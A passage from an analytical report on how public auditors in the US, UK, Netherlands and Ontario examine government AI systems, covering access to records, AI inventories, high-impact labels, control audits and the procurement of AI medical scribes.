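To examine the model itself, the auditor has to go to whoever holds it. If another federal agency holds it, section 716 applies there as it does at ICE. If a vendor holds it, GAO's access depends on the contract clauses, and under a commercial contract that access stops at the prime contractor. A British auditor in the same position could demand only what the department held or controlled, so access would depend on what rights the department had reserved in the contract.

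### Trade secrets, classified records and fraudsters

Vendors often regard their code, training data and parameters as trade secrets, which lose their value if competitors see them. Agencies that run fraud models argue that people who know what triggers an investigation will avoid triggering one. Some records in security work are classified. These are good reasons not to publish the records, but an auditor can read them without publishing them.

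Section 716 requires GAO to keep an agency's record as confidential as the head of that agency must, and GAO's staff face the same statutory penalties for unauthorised disclosure as the agency's staff. NAO staff who see British tax records have a similar statutory duty of confidentiality. Under guidance from HMRC, the UK's tax authority, its staff should ask the NAO which audit a request belongs to and why it wants the documents, and let its auditors read them on HMRC's premises where possible. An auditor working under these conditions could examine the rules in a fraud model and publish only the model's error rates, which would give a fraudster very little help in avoiding detection.

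In its DOGE audits, GAO similarly called the people concerned "employee A" and "employee B" but published what their accounts allowed them to do.

Vendors still have some reason to worry. The American confidentiality rule refers to the agency from which GAO obtained a record, so it fits records from an agency better than records that come directly from a company. A company may therefore want a written agreement before it shares anything. The statute also does not authorize withholding information from Congress, and a company may trust GAO's auditors but not every legislator who could ask to see what they collected.

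Section 716 does not exempt records merely because they are classified, and an auditor with the right clearance can read them. The exception for intelligence activities is a firmer legal barrier than classification. For an app like ICE's, the exception for law enforcement records is more relevant. The President or the director of OMB could invoke it by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work.

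Confidential access can address only objections about secrecy. It does not make a request less burdensome, settle a dispute over GAO's authority, or reassure an agency that fears its records will help the other side in a lawsuit. If the auditor publishes an error rate but keeps the cases behind it confidential, outsiders also cannot repeat the calculation, so the public has to trust the auditor instead of the agency.

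## Checking official lists of AI systems

An auditor cannot ask for a system's logs without knowing that the system exists, so official lists are a natural place to start. US federal law requires agencies to keep an inventory of their current and planned AI uses and to publish it, with some exceptions. The Dutch government has a public Algorithm Register. Each list is also a claim about what the government runs. Auditors can check whether its entries are accurate and whether the systems they find in use are on it.

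The auditor tests accuracy by picking an entry on the list, finding the system and checking that the description is right. To test completeness, the auditor picks a system in use and looks for its entry. Auditors have long checked warehouse stock the same way, tracing items in both directions between the ledger and the shelves.

The completeness of a list is harder to test than its accuracy. If an agency runs 40 systems but lists only 20, an auditor could confirm that all 20 entries are accurate and find no sign of the others. To find the missing systems, the auditor needs a separate record of what the agency runs, and no single record covers everything.

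### Tracing entries to systems

Many US agencies have published lists with faulty entries. In a review published in December 2023, GAO compared civilian agencies' AI inventories with the government's instructions for compiling them. Twenty of the 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, about 200 of them in operation, and three reported none. Five of the 20 gave full information for every use, but the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as entries that omitted a system's stage of development. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

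This kind of comparison mainly finds missing or contradictory entries. An agency whose entries were complete and plausible but wrong could have done well, and the three agencies that reported no AI might have had some.

In February 2024, GAO looked more closely at the two cybersecurity systems on the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) list of AI systems. Officials told GAO that one of them was not AI. DHS reviewed entries before adding them but acknowledged that it did not confirm whether they were AI. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole list, and GAO based its report of the mistake on what officials said.

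GAO recommended that the department verify its entries. It closed the recommendation after the department wrote guidance in October 2024 that made an inventory manager in each component responsible for accuracy. The guidance establishes who should check the entries, but someone would have to test them again to know whether they are now accurate.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses on its internal list in June 2025. In an audit published in March 2026, GAO found at least one flaw in each of 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. GAO looked for empty fields, duplicates and inconsistent dates, and compared some entries with technical documents. It did not verify the content of every entry, so there may have been more errors.

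GAO also objected to an entry that combined three uses of one model. The IRS had built the model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now used it to choose returns that looked risky. IRS officials saw no need for separate entries because all three uses had a similar goal. GAO replied that the uses could differ in their risks, benefits and start dates, and that one might count as high-impact while another did not. Combined entries also make the number of entries an unreliable measure of the number of uses.

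### Finding the systems that are missing

The IRS list also left out some systems, including the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometrics. GAO had reported the ID.me omission in a separate 2025 audit. Officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI, so a survey of them would have missed it too. The list also left out several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information. The investigators' unit said the 2024 instructions had been unclear about commercial tools, and it planned to add seven uses.

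Auditors can look for missing systems in several places, each with its own gaps:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and payments | Systems the agency bought, and from whom | Systems that staff built, free tools, and AI inside a wider service |
| Network logs | Traffic to outside AI services | AI on a contractor's computers |
| Surveys and interviews | Experiments and home-made tools | Systems that staff do not recognise as AI or prefer not to report |
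| Other audits, lawsuits and news reports | Systems an agency chose not to publish | Systems that have attracted no attention |

Contracts are a promising way to check the IRS's AI list, because about 80 per cent of the listed uses involved contracts in some way. Procurement officials warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without naming the technology, so a search for "AI" can miss them. The IRS had software with an AI-enabled search of contract documents, which was on the list. As of May 2025 it had no plans to search its contracts for AI, but it later agreed to GAO's recommendation to identify existing contracts that involve AI.

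An auditor can use a separate source to estimate how many AI systems an official list omits. In an invented case, an agency's list has 120 genuine entries. The auditor finds 50 AI systems in a random sample of contracts, and 30 of them, or 60 per cent, are on the list. If the list covers the same share of all the agency's systems, the agency has about 200. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 166 to 260. The estimate also assumes that bought systems are as likely to be listed as any others. If officials overlook bought systems more often, as the IRS did with ID.me, the true total is lower than 200. The true total is higher if secret systems appear in neither the contracts nor the list.

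Even a single contract can help auditors find an AI system missing from an official list. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms and lends to them, published its first AI inventory only in March 2026, and its officials told GAO they could not determine why they had not published one earlier. In September its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found that the inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency had signed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir in January, and that federal contracting documents called it a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". An auditor who saw that title could ask what the pilot was and whether the inventory included it.

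The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations about their AI and in October 2024 reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Only 5 per cent were in the Algorithm Register. This figure understates the register's coverage, because the 433 include 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had abandoned. Excluding those leaves at least 125 systems, and even if every registered system were among them, the register would cover less than a fifth. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so its count also omits any systems they forgot or concealed.

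The 74 uses in the NAO's survey of British public bodies date from autumn 2023, and later counts elsewhere are much larger. GAO found that reported uses at 11 US agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The Department of Defense is exempt from the inventory requirement, but its officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses as of February 2026.

Definitions affect these totals. The US count nearly doubled from 2023 to 2024, even though agencies no longer had to list every regression model, however simple.

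### Three verdicts on the Homeland Security list

DHS runs border control and immigration enforcement, and its list has had more scrutiny than most. In early 2025 its inspector general praised the department's progress on AI but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). One problem was that the department left 66 AI uses on its internal inventory out of its public reporting without any formal justification. The omitted uses included a facial recognition system at ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

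Internal records that campaign groups obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit point to a similar gap. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, ICE had about 42 AI tools in operation in May 2024, but only 23 appeared on the public list.

Agencies may leave sensitive uses and some research off their public lists, so a gap between an internal and a public list is not always a breach. The IRS placed 65 of its 126 uses in those categories. An auditor with both lists can identify every use the agency withheld and ask why, but comparing them will not reveal a system that is missing from both.

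In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) include all the required information in its list of AI uses. GAO still found gaps in the next list. DHS published a new list in January 2026 with 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement. In February, GAO found that this list contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

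Eight months later, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the public could not use the entries to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

These verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions. The inspector general asked whether the department had justified leaving uses out of its earlier public reporting. GAO asked whether the entries in a later list contained the information that the rules require. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford asked whether a reader could learn enough from those entries to judge the systems. In its entry for the face-matching app Mobile Fortify, for example, the department filled in the field on monitoring for harm with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results, such as an error rate.

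Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also make the broader charge that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. This claim about compliance could contradict GAO's finding if it concerned the same fields in the same version of the department's list. But the department revised the list after GAO checked it, and deleted some information.

### Who decides that a system is high-impact

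The most important field on a US list records whether a system is high-impact, because OMB's minimum practices are mandatory only for high-impact systems. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but the agency that would have to follow the practices can determine that a particular system is not high-impact.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found the same conflict of interest in its survey. It concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their AI systems as low risk, because European Union law bans systems with unacceptable risks and sets extra conditions for high-risk ones. The organisations had labelled most of their systems "minimal risk". Many of those labels may be right, because about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as converting speech to text. But the organisations had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of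 their systems, so some labels may be based on little analysis.

American disputes concern the phrase "a principal basis" in OMB's definition of high-impact AI. ICE uses Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE) to find people's addresses. EconoTimes reports that DHS lists ELITE as a system that was presumed high-impact but determined not to be. DHS says that ELITE extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and that officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

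Froude (2026), who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, rejects this kind of defence in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Froude argues that people who have seen an AI system's output cannot review it independently, and cannot see what the system left out. If a final human decision were enough to avoid the label, agencies could avoid it for almost any tool.

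Taken literally, Froude's argument would make almost every tool high-impact, since any information influences the person who reads it. OMB requires more than influence, because the tool's output must be "a principal basis" for a decision. But the word "a" means a decision can have more than one principal basis, so an officer's review does not by itself rule out that a tool is high-impact.

The argument is more convincing for the department's surveillance towers, which use AI to detect people. The department says the AI "merely alerts" border agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents also cannot review a person whom the tower failed to detect.

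For ELITE, an auditor could examine how officers use the addresses. Logs might show how often officers rejected an address and which other sources they consulted before acting. If officers usually acted within seconds and checked nothing else, the department's account of their review would be hard to believe. A high acceptance rate alone would not show that officers reviewed carelessly, because the addresses might be correct. The auditor would need to count how many of the wrong addresses officers had caught.

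In 2026, agencies had another reason to avoid labelling a system high-impact, because OMB required high-impact systems to meet its minimum practices by 3 April. An agency that was behind could finish the work, switch the system off, or decide that the system was not high-impact.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the revised list DHS published in July with the January version and found several changes. Customs and Border Protection lowered the label on a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about risk management. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the department says the tool became operational in September 2025. Pilot status may exempt the tool from the minimum practices. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries.

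Other changes were easier to defend. The department lowered the label on a database of visa applicants, explaining that officers use it only as an advanced search tool, and raised the label on an airport screening tool. The changes therefore do not prove that officials were evading the rules. Auditors should still save each version of a list, because the deleted text indicates which records to request. If Customs and Border Protection did assess the risks of its identity tool, the assessment should still exist, and GAO can demand it.

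The SBA's missing fraud pilot led to a similar dispute. The inspector general believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop. Under OMB's rules, the agency will still apply that process to its own systems.

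An auditor can test an agency's labels by re-performance. Two auditors could classify a random sample of systems from their documents and logs, without seeing the agency's labels, and then compare results. Some disagreement is inevitable because the phrase "a principal basis" is loose. If the agency were merely careless, its labels should be too high about as often as too low. If nearly all the disagreements were over systems the agency labelled low, the auditor would have good evidence of bias, even if each label was defensible on its own.

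## Checking documents, controls and officials' answers

Once auditors know that a system exists, they usually examine how its owners manage it. In the most common form of AI audit, they choose a set of practices that a well-run system should follow, ask the agency for documents, interview the responsible officials, and rate each practice as met, partly met or not met. They don't need the code or a working copy of the system, and they can use much the same list of practices for a fraud model as for a face-matching app.

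The ratings depend on what the agency supplies. An auditor who receives no monitoring plan may not know whether the agency lacks one or failed to hand it over, and the rating is likely to be the same either way.

### Eleven practices for one privacy tool

GAO used this method on one tool, Automated PII Detection, in its February 2024 audit of AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as a name or telephone number.

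The tool belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS. CISA runs a service through which companies, public bodies and foreign partners share information about cyber threats in real time. Reports of attacks may include unrelated personal details. The tool flags text that looks like personal information, and an analyst confirms or rejects each flag and removes whatever is irrelevant to the threat.

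GAO chose 11 of the 31 practices in its framework. It wanted practices that suited an early stage of AI adoption, mattered for this tool and together covered all four of the framework's headings. The auditors read technical specifications, workflows, test plans and descriptions of the data, and interviewed the officials who managed the tool. They then rated each practice on a five-step scale. "Fully implemented" meant that CISA's evidence showed it had fully or largely addressed the relevant questions. "Not implemented" meant that CISA provided no evidence that it had addressed any of them.

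CISA had fully implemented four practices, such as involving stakeholders, writing technical specifications and complying with relevant laws. It had implemented five others to varying degrees. For example, it had set goals for the tool, including sharing threat information quickly while protecting personal details, but did not consistently measure progress towards all of them. It had not implemented the remaining two practices, which were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether those data were reliable.

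Four out of 11 doesn't measure how well the tool works. GAO describes the sources and reliability of data as essential to a model's accuracy, so failing the two checks on data could matter more than passing several others. Even if CISA had involved every stakeholder and written excellent specifications, the tool could still have missed half the names.

The evidence behind the findings also varied in strength. GAO attributes its finding on the two data practices to CISA officials. Their admission is fairly credible, because officials gain little by inventing a failure. The same officials said that screening for personal information would take longer without the tool. This claim favours CISA, and GAO reported it only as something they said. To test it, an auditor would have to time analysts working with and without the tool.

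### What a closed recommendation shows

GAO made a recommendation for each of the seven practices that fell short, and an eighth about the department's list. DHS agreed with all of them. By January 2025 GAO had marked all eight "Closed – Implemented". The seven about the tool closed on the following evidence:

| What GAO asked CISA to do | What CISA produced | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Measure progress towards all the tool's goals | Metrics, on a dashboard that analysts check monthly | September 2024 |
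| Document how it tests performance | Standard procedures for testing | October 2024 |
| Document how it optimises the tool | Standard procedures for optimisation | December 2024 |
| Set procedures and frequencies for monitoring | A monitoring plan | December 2024 |
| Define who is responsible for what | A document on roles | January 2025 |
| Document the sources of the data | A design and specifications document | January 2025 |
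| Assess the reliability of the data | An assessment report | January 2025 |

Five of these seven items describe duties, designs or procedures. The dashboard and the assessment report are closer to evidence of outcomes, because both involve measuring what the tool did.

Auditors who test financial controls distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A rule that two people must sign every large payment may be well designed, but the auditor still has to check some payments for both signatures. CISA's monitoring plan is evidence of design. To show that the plan was carried out, CISA would need a record of each check the plan required, with the date, the result and what staff did about any fault. GAO's published reasons for closing the recommendation describe the plan but no completed checks.

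GAO had also asked CISA to document the data it used to develop the tool. According to GAO, the resulting document explains how outside partners submit threat information in a format the tool can read. The tool processes that information in use, but CISA may or may not have used the same data to develop it. A reader would have to see the document itself to find out whether the development data covered only a narrow range of names.

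The Defense Department met the intent of another recommendation, on its AI strategy, in a similar way. According to GAO, the department issued guidance in March 2024 that describes an annual review of whether the strategy needs updating. GAO could count the recommendation as met before anyone had carried out such a review.

GAO does not close a recommendation just because an agency promises to act. It had asked the Defense Department for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. In August 2024, the department sent a plan to classify the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish the work. GAO kept the recommendation open, and by September 2025 it had received nothing further from the department.

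Other auditors use similar labels that are easy to misread. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers have agreed to carry it out or have proposed a remedy, and "closed" only when the inspector general has verified the action.

A closed recommendation is good evidence that the agency did what the auditor asked, which in CISA's case was mostly to write things down. If the auditor asks for metrics, the agency can satisfy the request by creating them, regardless of the results.

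### What this tells a reader about errors

GAO lists the rate of false detections among CISA's new metrics but does not give the figure. Readers can tell that CISA has had a way to track false detections since September 2024, but not how often the tool makes them.

Even a published rate of false detections would cover only cases where the tool flags text that is not personal information, which wastes an analyst's time. If the tool misses a name, the service may pass it to companies and foreign governments, which is the harm the tool is meant to prevent. The other metrics GAO names, the number of detections and the time from detection to dissemination, don't count misses either. CISA told GAO that it also tests the tool on samples with various name and number formats. Those tests should reveal misses, but GAO doesn't report the results.

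Suppose partners send in 10,000 submissions, of which 200 contain personal information. The tool flags 150 of those 200 and wrongly flags another 50. The dashboard would show 200 detections, a quarter of them false. It would show the same figures if 1,000 submissions contained personal information and the tool had missed 850. Analysts who looked only at flagged submissions could not tell the two cases apart.

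An auditor could find out by reading a random sample of the 9,800 submissions that the tool did not flag. If 5 out of 1,000 contained personal information, the tool would have missed about 49 submissions in total, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 114. That range would mean it misses between 10 and 43 per cent of the submissions it should catch. If 87 out of 1,000 contained personal information, the total missed would be about 850. This check requires many hours of reading but does not require access to the code.

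### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covered nine organisations at once, with one algorithm from each. The Court chose algorithms that were in current use, affected citizens or businesses, and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex algorithms. It assessed all nine against the basic requirements in its 2021 framework, and three met every one:

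| Organisation | What the algorithm does | What the Court found |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
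| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses get Covid-19 support | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Several failures, including no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether foreign nationals have already registered | Several failures; no agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |
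| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Several failures; no agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without authorisation could therefore have corrupted or deleted data, and the organisation might have struggled to find out who.

The identity office had a more basic problem, because it had outsourced its algorithm and could not independently verify that the algorithm judged photographs correctly. It had no reliable way to notice if the algorithm rejected good photographs of some groups more often than others, and the Court warned that discrimination could result. This finding refutes any claim by the office to have checked the algorithm's accuracy itself, though it does not show whether the algorithm was accurate.

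The Court describes its method as gathering information from several sources and assessing the algorithms against its framework. It mentions no test of the algorithms' outputs and gives no error rates. The driver-testing office may therefore meet every basic requirement and still use a system that wrongly declares some people unfit to drive. Similarly, the Court's finding that the police did not check their forecasts for bias does not show that the forecasts were biased.

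An audit of controls also cannot determine whether people would be better off without a badly managed algorithm. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using a different algorithm, which assessed applications for personal care budgets. The Court found that stopping carried risks too, because staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. To compare working with and without the algorithm, an auditor would have to measure mistakes and missed misuse in both cases.

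The minister responsible for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings with the organisations concerned. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit called their response particularly worrying.

### What questionnaire answers can prove

In October 2026 GAO published a review of Responsible AI, the US Defense Department's approach to ensuring that AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The department set out six principles for it, called tenets, in 2021 and a plan with 64 lines of work in 2022.

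GAO sent a questionnaire to ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI system. According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the review, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten parts were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The systems included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

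Respondents answered between June and August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their system's requirements matched the department's tenets. Seven said staff would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not.

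The unfavourable answers are the most useful, because a military office has no obvious reason to tell an auditor falsely that its system lacks matching requirements. GAO received four such answers, and even one would cast serious doubt on any claim by the department that all its AI systems had requirements based on its tenets. The auditor should still check the system's specifications, because a respondent may have overlooked a requirement that is worded differently. A system without matching requirements is also not necessarily unsafe, since its developers may have tested it thoroughly for other reasons.

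A "don't know" answer is harder to interpret. The office may have had no monitoring plan, or it may have had one that the person who filled in the form had never seen. The auditor can settle this by asking the office for the plan.

The seven favourable answers about monitoring are self-attestation, and they show only that respondents expected monitoring to happen. To check whether it did, an auditor could return a year after deployment and ask for the results.

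Answers about ten systems are also weak evidence about the hundreds of others in the department, and GAO warned against generalising from its sample. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 12 and 74 per cent.

Questionnaires are a good way to discover obstacles that an auditor might not have thought to ask about. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said vendors' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms. An auditor can then ask which systems have gone without the tools, and what the Air Force accepted as proof instead.

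GAO took other findings from officials and the department's records. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department described problems in that period that meetings could have helped with. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 lines of work were incomplete in April. These findings show that the department had not completed its plan, but not whether any weapon or intelligence tool worked badly as a result.

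### Do these audits reward paperwork?

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September 2026 report from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data for their AI systems, but only one of five cases had documents describing the tests. The other four had no testing documents, though staff may have done the work without recording it. Managers admitted that they had not made documentation a priority. The IRS accepted the inspector general's recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

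The four undocumented cases illustrate an old complaint about auditing, that an agency can get a worse rating for careful data tests with poor records than for superficial tests with excellent records.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, developed the general argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that auditors increasingly inspect an organisation's own systems of control instead of its work, a practice he called the "control of control". Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to inspect. Sometimes a few specialists satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit has little to do with the work. In other cases, staff reorganise the work around what the auditors can check and may neglect what they cannot. In both cases, the audit provides reassurance that its evidence does not justify.

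In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied the argument to AI. They warned that audits without clear standards can give false assurance and so help to excuse harmful systems. The term "audit-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company uses superficial environmental gestures to improve its image.

That danger is greatest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. GAO and the Netherlands Court of Audit do not work for the bodies they audit, and both published unwelcome findings. But Power's argument also applies when the auditor is honest. CISA could truthfully tell Congress that it had implemented all of GAO's recommendations, and a legislator could easily conclude that independent auditors had found the tool accurate.

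Defenders of these audits can reply, first, that a missing control is a real defect, which auditors can report before any harm occurs. The six Dutch organisations that did not know who had access to their algorithms were exposed to tampering whether or not it had occurred. Testing the algorithms' outputs on a single day could have missed this risk, because the results could have been correct even if someone was able to tamper with the system the next day.

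A missing record can also disprove a claim that an agency follows the rules. The IRS's AI policy requires a senior official to set up processes for documenting and evaluating the agency's AI systems, with independent reviews of all high-impact ones. If the agency claimed to follow this policy in full, four cases without testing documents would be strong evidence against that claim, even if staff had done the tests. An auditor can make this kind of finding without knowing how to measure fairness or having access to the model.

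The most persuasive part of the reply is that outcome tests themselves depend on records. The same inspector general tried to assess whether IRS chatbots gave taxpayers effective and efficient service. Bramwell explains in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that this was difficult because the IRS had no performance measures for the chatbots and its data were unreliable. An auditor could still put new questions to the chatbots, as the Canadian auditors did with Charlie, but could not reconstruct how well the chatbots had served earlier users. If CISA has kept the monthly figures from its dashboard, a future auditor can ask for them, check a sample against the original submissions and look for trends. GAO's request for metrics therefore made it easier to test the tool later, though the request did not itself test the tool.

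This reply justifies bad ratings but gives much less support to good ones, because a control can exist, and even operate, without working well. Canada's tax agency, for example, routinely checked its telephone answers and still overrated them. Power's complaint therefore applies mainly when readers take a clean result as proof of good performance.

Auditors could reduce that risk by asking for results in their recommendations. GAO asked CISA to "develop metrics", and CISA did. If GAO had also asked for a year of results, including misses, it could not have closed the recommendation before about September 2025, and CISA would have had to produce an error rate. This would have meant more work for CISA, and GAO would have had to check the figures.

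## Checking what agencies knew when they bought AI

Agencies can most easily demand test results before they sign a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. The procurement file shows whether they did. It normally holds the buyer's requirements, the bids, the vendors' evidence, the evaluators' scores and comments, and the signed contract. An auditor can compare these documents to establish what the buyer required, what each vendor proved, and what the buyer accepted without proof.

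The file is strong evidence partly because officials write most of it before anyone has criticised the system, so it shows what they knew when they chose it. If a department later says that it tested its fraud model thoroughly, the auditor can look up which test results officials had seen when they signed the contract. The buyer also keeps the file, so an auditor can usually read it even if the vendor will not let anyone examine the model.

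The file has weaknesses too. Officials may write it to defend the decision against challenges from losing bidders, and its evidence goes out of date as the vendor changes the product.

### Ontario's list of approved AI scribes

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, set up a list of approved scribe vendors that took effect in April 2025. Clinics can buy from the list at a discount, use another product, or not use a scribe at all.

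The province's public bodies confidently recommended the listed products. Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) told clinicians that the products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy", and another of its notices called them "safe, secure, and vetted". OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools, promised "high-quality, reliable products" on its page *AI scribes*. These statements make claims about safety and accuracy as well as compliance.

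The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) compared such assurances with the procurement file. The office is provincial but uses the same method as national offices. The auditors read the request for bids, the bids, the vendors' supporting documents and the evaluators' assessments, and interviewed staff. They also looked at other systems, including an online identity check.

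The competition had two stages. Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored those that had made the declarations:

| What the evaluators scored | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
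| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| General security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Outside auditor's security report | 20 | 7 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats, including several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy therefore made up 4 per cent of the score and bias controls 2 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a vendor's presence in the province. Bidders needed 371 points, and no single criterion had a minimum. A bidder that scored zero on accuracy, bias controls and security, which was worth 93 points, could still have reached 407. If it lost only the 63 security points for general controls and earned the other 30, it could have reached 437.

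Probably no real bidder had such an odd profile, but the average scores support a similar conclusion. A vendor with the average score in every row would still have passed, with 377 points, after losing the 28 points for accuracy, bias, threat and privacy assessments, and the outside security report. A bidder with no presence in Ontario would have needed every other available point to pass, because 530 minus 159 is exactly 371.

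Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight in future, saying the weight was appropriate if the mandatory requirements were counted along with the scored ones. This is reasonable as a general point about scoring, since a bidder who fails a mandatory requirement is out whatever its score. But the vendors passed the first stage by declaring that they complied, so counting those requirements gives more weight to untested claims. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future AI procurements, which would solve most of the problem even if the weights stayed the same.

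### What the evaluators found in the notes

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their products and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, the provincial health agency, assessed. So the buyer carried out these tests, and the auditors drew their findings on accuracy from the evaluators' comments.

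The evaluators had found errors in the notes from all 20 vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as adding a referral for therapy or stating "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

The auditors found that 17 of the 20 products left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Six did so in both tests and 11 in only one. The chart that summarises the errors in the auditors' report uses the figure of six, so a reader who looks only at the chart would think the problem much rarer than it was. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, 23 of the 40 notes lacked important mental health details.

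None of these figures is an error rate for medical notes in general. "Twelve of 20" counts products that got a drug wrong at least once, so it doesn't mean that 60 per cent of notes name the wrong drug. The 40 notes also came from only two recordings, which makes them much weaker evidence about everyday performance than notes from 40 recordings would be. If one of the two recordings contained a drug name that was hard to hear, that word alone could account for the errors in all 12 products.

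The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited them, but Supply Ontario did not require a live demonstration, so a vendor could have run a recording ten times and submitted the best result. This makes good results less credible, but it makes the errors in the submitted notes stronger evidence of poor performance, because vendors had every reason to send their best work.

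The auditors recommended mandatory live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed to "consider" them. A demonstration would make tampering harder, but evaluators could watch only a few conversations. Buyers would learn more by running each product themselves on a larger set of recordings that the vendor had never heard.

### What Supply Ontario took on trust

Supply Ontario had less evidence on security than on accuracy. It asked bidders for security documents or a timeline for providing them. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security report or certificate, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessment, though all 20 declared that they maintained the necessary documents.

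The nine vendors that did send an outside report or certificate provided better evidence, but Supply Ontario made limited use of it. One accepted form was a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls, such as restrictions on access to data, worked over a period. The evaluators checked whether such reports arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but they did not check whether the reports covered the controls they would expect for the risks of AI.

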